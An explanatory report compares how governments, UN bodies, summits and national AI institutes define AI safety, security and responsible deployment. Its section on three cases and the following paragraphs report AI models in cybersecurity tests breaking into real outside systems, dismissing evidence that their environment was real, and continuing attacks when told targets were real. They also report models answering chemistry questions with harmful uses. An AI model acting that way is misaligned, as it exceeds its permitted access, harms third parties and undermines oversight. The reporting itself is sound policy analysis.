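# How national governments define and argue for AI safety and responsible deployment in international forums

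## Where governments state their positions on AI, and what those statements commit them to

Governments now regularly discuss artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations, in smaller groups such as the G7 and BRICS, and at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Nearly all of them want AI to be "safe", "responsible" or "trustworthy", but they mean different things by these words and use them to support different demands.

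The number of heads of state and government who raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week, held each September in New York, rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026. The count comes from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, in a UN News report that Global Issues carried as *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It is a count of mentions, so it would include a president's call for cheaper computing power as well as a call for a treaty.

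A national position on AI is what a government tells other governments it wants. Speeches are the fullest record of it, because no partner has to agree to the wording. Joint statements show what a government could accept in agreement with others. UN votes are clearer but less detailed, so delegations often add an explanation of vote, a short statement of how they interpret the text or which paragraph they reject. At summits, governments can endorse a declaration, but a missing name is hard to interpret because the government may object or may not have been invited.

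A government can also speak at a forum without signing its statement. The Embassy of India in Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026) records that India's prime minister addressed the G7 session on AI in June 2026 as a guest. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), issued the same day, includes a paragraph on AI and lists Egypt, Kenya and South Korea as supporting partners. India is not on that list, so only the speech is evidence of its view.

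### Instruments, from treaty to chair's summary

Government texts on AI differ greatly in legal force. Treaties rank highest because they create legal duties for those who join them. The one broad treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union. A government that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, but its duties begin only after it ratifies the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty enters into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. According to Data Phoenix, the convention enters into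 force three months after it receives five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three of those are still missing, and the convention does not yet oblige anyone to carry out its terms.

Even under this treaty, parties can choose whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or deal with companies through other suitable measures. Norway declared that it would apply the principles directly, while Ukraine declared that it would use other measures.

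In its resolutions, the UN General Assembly can give orders to the UN's own bodies, but it can mostly only make recommendations to states. In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Assembly "establishes" two new bodies, "decides" when one of them will meet and "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General, within existing resources, but it only "encourages" states and companies to help pay for the work. The Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and had 125 co-sponsors. Lele and Pradhan (2026) point out in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* that it had no immediate binding effect either.

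A leaders' declaration is a political text that governments endorse without legal obligation. Any force it has comes from reputation and from the instructions that leaders give their own officials. In their June 2026 statement, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of the newest models, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", so the statement at least assigns tasks to specific groups. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the BRICS leaders recognised in September 2026 that AI offers immense opportunities for growth and sustainable development, but this recognition does not require their governments to do anything further.

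Voluntary codes commit states even less, because governments write or broker them for companies to follow. The G7 issued one for organisations developing advanced AI in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, has since set up a framework for companies to report how they apply it, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

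The chair's summary, in which whoever ran the meeting describes what happened, ranks lowest. It binds nobody, and the participants need not agree with it. Chairs also issue one when participants cannot agree on a joint text. When BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026 and could not agree on the Middle East, India issued its own statement as host and noted the differing views of "some members" (Defence24, *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East*, 2026).

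This ranking is by legal force, and higher-ranked statements are not always more precise. In a non-binding ministerial statement at Seoul, 27 states committed to working out shared thresholds for "severe risks" from the most capable models. Resolution 79/325 ranks higher but contains nothing as specific.

### The forums

Resolution 79/325 created the two UN bodies that matter most here. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes the names and the General Assembly appoints them. The Panel writes one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly wanted the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive",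 so the experts may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and their co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. It is open to all UN member states and observers, and to accredited companies, universities and civil society groups, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026). Its agenda includes safe systems, human rights, computing capacity for developing countries and open-source models. Neither body may deal with military AI.

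The Dialogue cannot make rules. The co-chairs of the first session, from El Salvador and Estonia, closed their work on 8 September 2026 with an 18-page summary, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next co-chairs have a harder job, because the resolution requires them to hold talks between governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. Those understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

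The other forums are smaller, and their membership shapes what they can agree on. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined its leaders for the first working session of this kind, according to the G7 Research Group (2026). BRICS has grown from the five countries in its name to eleven (CADE, *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges*, 2025). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, according to The Capitolist. It includes all seven G7 countries and the largest members of BRICS.

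Hosts have a good deal of power over the agenda. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, then set a narrow programme for its own presidency (Sidiropoulos, 2025, *The U.S. G20 Presidency*). The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists three themes, including "limiting regulatory burdens" and "pioneering new technologies and innovations". The leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, according to the South Asian Herald.

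The OECD works mainly through principles and measurement. Its 2019 AI Principles became the basis for the G20's own, and in 2024 it merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), according to the OECD. GPAI has a wider membership than the OECD, including India, Brazil and Senegal. China is not a member, which Lele and Pradhan see as limiting the reach of any norms GPAI develops. When GPAI's ministerial council met in New Delhi in February 2026, the published result was a co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026).

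Governments also state their positions at the AI summits, which have no charter or permanent secretariat. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. South Korea followed in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported. Each host picks the theme, which has changed over time. The Bletchley summit covered misuse and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion, which some critics thought diluted the series.

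The early summits led to new institutions. At Bletchley, the British government announced a permanent AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI models and develops ways to measure their risks. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of such institutes, whose official names vary by country.

| Forum | Who belongs | What it produces | Latest and next meeting | Source |
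|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states; accredited non-state groups may attend | Co-chairs' summary | Geneva, 6–7 July 2026; New York, 3–4 May 2027 | Digital Watch; NYU Center on International Cooperation |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Annual report | Preliminary report, Geneva, July 2026 | United Nations |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Leaders' statements, voluntary code | Évian, 15–17 June 2026 | G7 Research Group |
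| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Leaders' declarations | Johannesburg, November 2025; Miami, 14–15 December 2026 | The Capitolist; South Asian Herald |
| BRICS | Eleven countries | Leaders' declarations | New Delhi, September 2026 | CADE; Zhang |
| OECD and GPAI | 46 countries in GPAI | Principles, reporting frameworks, summaries | GPAI Council, New Delhi, 20 February 2026 | Digital Watch; GPAI |
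| Council of Europe | 46 European states; outsiders may join the AI treaty | Treaty | Ministers' session, Chișinău, May 2026 | Council of Europe |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations, company pledges | New Delhi, February 2026; Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Lele and Pradhan; Swissinfo |

Some of the names are easy to confuse. Two declarations from 2026 are called the New Delhi Declaration, one from the AI summit in February and one from BRICS in September. France hosted another AI meeting in November 2026, and its Paris Declaration is a different text from that of the 2025 summit. The special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown that same month is also not part of the summit series.

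### How a bloc speaks, and how its members speak for themselves

Many governments often speak through a negotiating bloc, a group of states that agrees on a common position and often has one member present it. The largest at the UN is the G77 and China, which represents well over a hundred developing countries. The country in the chair circulates a draft, members propose changes until none objects, and the chair reads out the result. A request from so many states is hard to ignore. Working through the bloc may also be the only practical way for a mission with a handful of diplomats to take a position on AI.

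Uruguay speaks for the Group of 77 in 2026. The group had a common statement ready in January, when consultations on the Global Dialogue opened (Group of 77, 2026). In July, Uruguay delivered the group's statement at the Dialogue itself, calling AI "first and foremost, a development issue". A joint statement contains only what every member can accept, so its omissions are hard to interpret. The July statement never mentions frontier models, which may be because members disagree about them or because they care more about other issues.

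Members can therefore align with the bloc and still speak for themselves. On 19 June 2026, for example, India's ambassador aligned the country with the statement Uruguay had delivered for the G77 and China, then made three points of India's own (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*). The country that speaks for the group also keeps its own policy. Uruguay signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2025 but did not mention this when it spoke for the group in July.

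Looser coalitions work in a similar way. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that at the Global Dialogue the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about forty countries of the Freedom Online Coalition, which wants AI governance based on human rights, and also announced the dates of Switzerland's own summit. Anyone quoting a minister therefore needs to check whether the minister was speaking for a coalition or for one country.

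### Why consensus texts are open to several readings

Diplomats prefer to adopt texts by consensus, which means that nobody objects strongly enough to block the text or force a vote. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 this way, according to its own record. Consensus gives every participant some influence over the wording, so drafters soften disputed phrases or leave terms undefined, and they often list all the conflicting priorities without ranking them.

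The drafts of resolution 79/325 show that negotiators made one clause steadily stricter without defining its key term, "non-military". In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the third draft, negotiators wrote that the new resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By the fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, the limit also covered everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and it stayed that way in the final text. The same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and an army, so one government can read the clause as keeping weapons off the agenda, and another as ruling out any discussion of what a model could do in military hands.

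Resolution 79/325 also leaves the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" undefined. The United States and China both accepted a similar phrase, "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", in the New Delhi AI summit declaration, which contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

Leaders adopt large declarations whole, so a government's name on one is weak evidence of what it thinks about any one paragraph. BRICS leaders adopted their September 2026 declaration, which includes passages on AI, only after talks over a dispute between Iran and the United Arab Emirates about the conflict in West Asia, as Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reported.

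The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees a trade-off for the UN, as for any universal forum, because the inclusiveness that makes it legitimate also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. That seems right for new commitments, but once a text is adopted, each side can still use its vague wording to hold the others to the part it cares about. India's ambassador did so in June 2026, when he called the Panel's mandate a "carefully negotiated balance" and asked the experts not to make risks their sole focus.

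## What governments mean by "AI safety" and "AI security"

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, but governments disagree about which harms count. Some reserve the term for severe dangers from frontier models, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that nobody can shut down. Others also include fake videos, breaches of privacy and wrongful decisions about welfare benefits. AI security means protecting against deliberate misuse of AI and against attacks on or by AI systems. The two terms overlap a good deal. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of the public bodies that test AI models.

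### Severe risks from frontier models

The narrow definition of AI safety became official at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, agreed that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. They said these risks could come from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

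In the preceding paragraph, the same governments took a much broader view, listing fairness, bias, privacy, accountability and deceptive content and calling all of these issues "critically important". But their work programme, which included shared research, safety testing and national policies based on risk, covered only the frontier risks. Governments can therefore cite the programme to support a narrow definition of safety or the list to support a broad one.

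The meaning of "frontier" is also unclear. The Bletchley Declaration applies the word to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", a category that stays narrow only if "today" moves forward with the technology. If "today" means November 2023, as a literal reading suggests, the category grows every year and now covers many models in ordinary use. Britain's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier.

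Britain adopted this view late. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British officials and legislators spent the years after 2016 mostly on bias, privacy and transparency. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines. The government's 2021 AI strategy left catastrophic risks to a section at the end. Priorities changed, though not completely, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. At Bletchley a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to test new models against "national security, safety and societal risks", according to the UK government (2023). China and India were not in that group.

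### Product safety, rights and the UN's definition

The European Union starts from how an AI system affects individuals. Its 2024 AI Act aims for a high level of protection for "health, safety, fundamental rights", as well as democracy, the rule of law and the environment. This approach comes partly from product law, which requires manufacturers to show that a machine or medical device will not injure its user, and partly from human rights law. Ritchie and colleagues note that the EU's 2018 plan for AI already called for "effective safeguards for the protection of fundamental rights and freedoms".

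The EU AI Act lists safety and rights as separate items on the same list. A European official might therefore call a discriminatory algorithm a rights failure and use "safety" only for physical injury, while agreeing that the law should deal with both. The Act also covers much of what worried governments at Bletchley, because it has a category of "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models.

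The UN General Assembly gives the broadest definition. It defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its first resolution on AI, 78/265, and did not define the phrase again in Resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted 78/265 without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the UN's library record of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

The General Assembly's resolution defines safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems as non-military systems that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible". They must also preserve privacy and fully respect human rights and international law. These requirements apply at eleven stages of a system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The definition is in the preamble and applies only "for the purpose of this resolution".

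This definition treats "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" as a single label for AI that is good in every way on the list. The resolution gives very little space to severe risks. The preamble's long list of dangers covers inequality, discrimination and threats to privacy, and ends with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". Some of the operative paragraphs are more concrete. In these, the General Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law, and encourages them to test for risks before a system goes into use.

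According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly handles military AI separately and passed its first resolution on it, 79/239, only on 24 December 2024.

### The Chinese word *anquan*

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and translators choose between the two English words by context. The British institute's original name, the AI Safety Institute, and its current one, the AI Security Institute, would normally be the same in Chinese unless the translator chose a less common word. Chinese officials who endorse "AI safety" in an English text may therefore mean something broader than their British or American counterparts do.

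In official use, *anquan* can extend to political and social order. China's main rules for chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), forbid content that undermines national unity or social stability. They also require an *anquan* assessment of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on problems specific to advanced AI, such as how to test a model for unplanned abilities or behaviour.

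Those rules date from 2023, and Chinese writing on the subject has since become much broader. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with contributors from Chinese state institutes and large technology companies. Under "AI safety and governance" it discusses models that break down under attack, deepfakes, cyberattacks and failures that spread between power, transport and finance. It also points to official Chinese documents that address loss of control. In this usage, *anquan* includes the worry about control raised at Bletchley as well as the stability of the state and its infrastructure. China's diplomats draw on the same broad idea when they argue for governance centred on the UN.

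### What changed when the institutes changed their names

Britain was the first to switch from "safety" to "security". On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security "from the start".

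Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle wrote that the department was still addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Kyle also kept loss of control within its remit, and warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Many people would call loss of control a safety problem, so the institute's new name describes its work less well than the letter does.

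The institute dropped one everyday harm, bias, but took on others, so its remit did not simply narrow. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to work on fraud, abuse images and other crimes. Fraud does not require a frontier model, and it has far more victims than biological weapons do. The institute seems to choose which harms to work on more by whether they involve a criminal or a threat to national security than by how severe they are.

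The AI Security Institute still describes its purpose as helping to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". It has studied models' hacking ability and how well chatbots persuade people, and published the persuasion results in *Science*. It also works with the defence ministry's laboratory on what models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. The paper adds that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill for access.

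The United States made a sharper break in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence. It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

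Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. That fits the centre's new diplomatic task, which has little to do with testing. The list of risks differs less from the British one, which also includes cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The word "demonstrable" is a larger difference, since Kyle wanted the institute to consider dangers whose extent nobody yet knows. Lutnick's examples also do not include loss of control.

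In autumn 2026 the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the new name does not limit the centre to machines cleverer than people. Much of the centre's known work still concerns dangerous AI capabilities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a 600-question chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions cover procedures that could be used for good or harm, and one aim is to measure "uplift", the help a model gives users beyond what they already know.

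Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. When a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it still answered in most cases. In November 2026 the centre, which is part of the standards agency NIST, asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

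According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced American models can hack, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. The White House did not release the framework, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot judge what counts as dangerous under it.

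The White House has also become more closely involved with the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that, as of November, some of the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If political staff direct the testers, the working definition of a "demonstrable" risk could change without the centre being renamed again.

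The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was the last to drop the word "safety". When nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, they used "AI safety" throughout their *Mission Statement* (2024). They planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and recognised the importance of "cultural and linguistic diversity". In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses "safety" only in the old name. The stated reason for the change is that the science of evaluation must keep pace with the technology. British ministers now speak of "trust" and adoption.

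The members, who include the United States, Japan and Kenya, did not change. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which is for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability and keep proper records, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Their next topic is AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Most of the document's advice would suit tests for bias as well as tests for weapons knowledge. That may be part of the new name's appeal, since governments can agree on how to measure something even when they disagree about which risks matter most. Canada and Singapore have kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

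### Three cases

A criminal might use a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person's face and voice, to pose as a company director and trick an employee into sending money.

The second case is drawn from four real incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. Its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

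An example of the third would be if a welfare office used AI to assess applications and the system wrongly refused people because it handled their language badly.

None of the official texts mentions these cases, so the answers below are inferences from their wording.

| Definition | Deepfake used for fraud | Frontier model that entered outside systems | Welfare system that fails on language | Source |
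|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: severe frontier risks | No, unless a frontier model makes the fraud possible on a very large scale | Yes, as an issue of control | No | UK government |
| British "security" | Yes, as a crime | Yes | No, because bias is outside the institute's focus | Kyle |
| American "demonstrable risks" | Probably not, unless it threatens national security | Yes for the ability to hack, unclear for the behaviour | No | US Department of Commerce |
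| EU: health, safety and rights | Partly, through rules on labelling | Yes, as a systemic risk | Yes, as a failure to protect rights | EU AI Act |
| UN: "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Yes | Yes, if the system is non-military | Yes | UN General Assembly |
| Chinese *anquan* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Zeng and colleagues; Özcan and colleagues |

Only the hacking case counts under every definition, though the reasons differ. It was a small-scale failure of control, which is what the signatories at Bletchley meant by "unintended issues". It was not misuse, because nobody asked the models to attack real companies, and it was not a full loss of control, because people could still stop the tests.

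A government that tests only for dangerous skills, such as hacking, can learn whether a model is able to break into a system, but not whether it will do so when nobody wants it to. The British institute studied the second question after a Claude model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was real did not make attacks less frequent in replays.

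Deepfakes divide governments along less familiar lines. Britain and China both count them as a safety or security problem, Britain because fraud is a crime and China because it also treats synthetic content as a matter of public order. China requires labels on AI-generated material, which Zeng and colleagues present as a safety measure. The General Assembly recommends watermarks and labels where technically feasible. The EU's Act also relies on disclosure and leaves fraud to criminal law, but disclosure rules do little against criminals who don't intend to comply.

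The UN's definition is the most useful in the welfare case. In resolution 78/265 the General Assembly encourages states to consider multilingualism in training data, to test systems for bias, and to give people notice, an explanation and "effective redress" when an automated decision harms them. Each of these would help the rejected applicants, although the resolution is not binding. China's 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, so *anquan* in its widest sense may cover the case, although such harms are far from central to the concept. The narrow definition excludes the case, however many people lose their income, because the system is neither at the frontier nor out of human control.

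### The case for a narrow definition and the case for a broad one

Supporters of a narrow definition argue that severe risks require specialised expertise. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a government needs chemists, staff with security clearance, and early access to the model. This is why the British institute works with a defence laboratory and the American centre with the intelligence agencies. The premise is sound, but it justifies specialised teams more than a narrow definition of "safety", since recognising that a welfare system misreads a minority language also takes specialists. Testing methods also carry over between subjects. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build tests like its chemistry benchmark "over and over again across any domains" that the government cares about.

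Their second premise is that a long list crowds out the worst dangers. Britain's 2021 strategy gives this some support, since it dealt mostly with bias and transparency and covered catastrophic risks only in a late section. Resolution 78/265 shows the same pattern. But a focus on the worst dangers can also crowd out other harms. When Britain took bias out of its institute's remit, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

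Another argument for putting severe risks first is that governments may not get a second chance. Özcan and colleagues point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them. They also argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety. Sceptics, including the Lords committee in 2018, used to reply that such dangers were speculative. That reply became much weaker in 2026, when models broke into real systems without anyone intending it. It still has some force for the most extreme scenarios, which go well beyond those incidents.

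The first argument for a broad definition is that most people encounter everyday harms before rare disasters. The Bletchley Declaration notes that AI is already in use in housing, employment, health and justice. Zeng and colleagues cite an OECD monitor in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. These categories are too wide to show how many incidents resembled the welfare case, and part of the rise must reflect wider use of AI and more reporting. Counting incidents also gives a misleading advertisement the same weight as a disabled power grid. The figures therefore support the claim that everyday harms are common, but they cannot show that those harms matter more than a rare disaster would.

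The next step in the argument is that common harms belong under "safety". Opponents can answer that countries already have discrimination law, consumer protection and courts, and that a wrongly refused applicant needs an appeal more than an AI institute. Britain has relied on existing regulators in this way for years. However, it admitted in its 2021 strategy that the approach could produce inconsistent or contradictory rules across sectors, as Ritchie and colleagues report. The approach also requires regulators with the staff and knowledge to examine an AI system, which many countries lack.

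The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raises a separate objection to calling the subject "security". It argues that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own, so using them in defence creates new threats to national security. An institute that works closely with the military may be well placed to find these weaknesses, or it may be reluctant to publicise them.

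On balance, the narrow definition is the better guide for a testing body, because such a body has limited staff and must choose what to examine. But it covers too little of what a government owes the people AI affects, so it is defensible only if another body handles the rest. Kyle's letter mentions a programme that supports new solutions to bias and a policy on AI assurance. As the letter describes them, neither makes anyone responsible for checking the welfare office's system before it starts refusing people.

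## What governments mean by "responsible deployment"

Responsible deployment means putting an AI system into use with testing, oversight, disclosure and someone answerable for harm. Governments readily endorse the phrase, but their joint texts seldom specify who has which of these duties. For example, a welfare office that assesses applications with AI has probably bought the system from a company, which may have built it on another company's model. If the system wrongly refuses people, any of the three could be at fault.

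### Development, release and deployment

Development means building a system, which includes collecting data, training a model and correcting its behaviour. Release means making the system available to others through an app, paid online access or published model weights. Deployment means using it for a particular purpose in a particular place, such as reading X-rays in a hospital. OpenAI does all three with ChatGPT, but in most countries the deployer is a local ministry, bank or hospital and the developer is a foreign company.

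Few governments have a frontier AI developer under their jurisdiction, but all of them have deployers. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN Scientific Panel's first report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Companies can rent computing power abroad, so these figures are only a rough guide to which countries can develop the largest models.

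The stage at which a duty applies therefore decides who has to carry it out. A duty to test new models for dangerous capabilities falls mostly on a few American and Chinese companies, while a duty to have an official review every refused benefit claim falls on welfare ministries everywhere, including those with no AI specialists. Countries that buy AI have good reason to want duties on developers, because a ministry cannot repair a defect inside someone else's model. Developers can reply that they don't know which language the applicants speak or what happens to people the system refuses. Both arguments are sound, and together they support splitting the duties according to who can see a problem and who can fix it.

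Release is harder to classify. A company that sells online access can still correct its model or cut off a customer, but a company that has published the weights can do neither. In June 2026 the United States created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order creating the scheme rules out any mandatory licence and does not directly mention testing, as Tanner and colleagues point out. Britain's AI Security Institute also gets early access to some models, but many governments first encounter a model when their citizens begin using it.

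Official wording can blur the distinction between developing and deploying AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published, pairs the "responsible development" of AI with "the adoption of reliable AI systems". Read literally, this wording requires developers to act responsibly but requires only that adopters receive reliable systems.

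### How "responsible" differs from "trustworthy", "human-centric" and "ethical"

The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, distinguish "responsible" from "trustworthy" most clearly. Their first part covers "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", where "trustworthy" describes the system and "responsible" describes the conduct of the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate it. A hospital can deploy a trustworthy system irresponsibly, for example by taking a model that reads adults' X-rays well and using it for small children. It can also deploy a mediocre system responsibly if it limits what the system does and checks every result.

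"Human-centric" is about whose interests count. The Principles cover this mainly under the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. "Ethical" is broader and refers to moral principles without specifying who must act on them. It is the main term in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI and the hardest of the four to check.

The other principles for those who build and use AI cover inclusive growth and well-being; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In the 2024 revision, governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. They also asked for risk management throughout a system's life. How much each organisation must do depends on its role, the context and its ability to act. This rule is fair but loose, because the developer and the welfare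 office can each argue that the other was better placed to act.

Most governments do not distinguish "responsible" from related words such as "safe", "ethical" and "trustworthy". The UN General Assembly's 2024 definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI lists "responsible" and "ethical" as qualities of the system, even though a model cannot be answerable for what it does. The OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action*, an article about the New Delhi summit, describes the mission of the Global Partnership on AI as "human-centric, safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". A ministry could not work out from that list what it has to do in practice.

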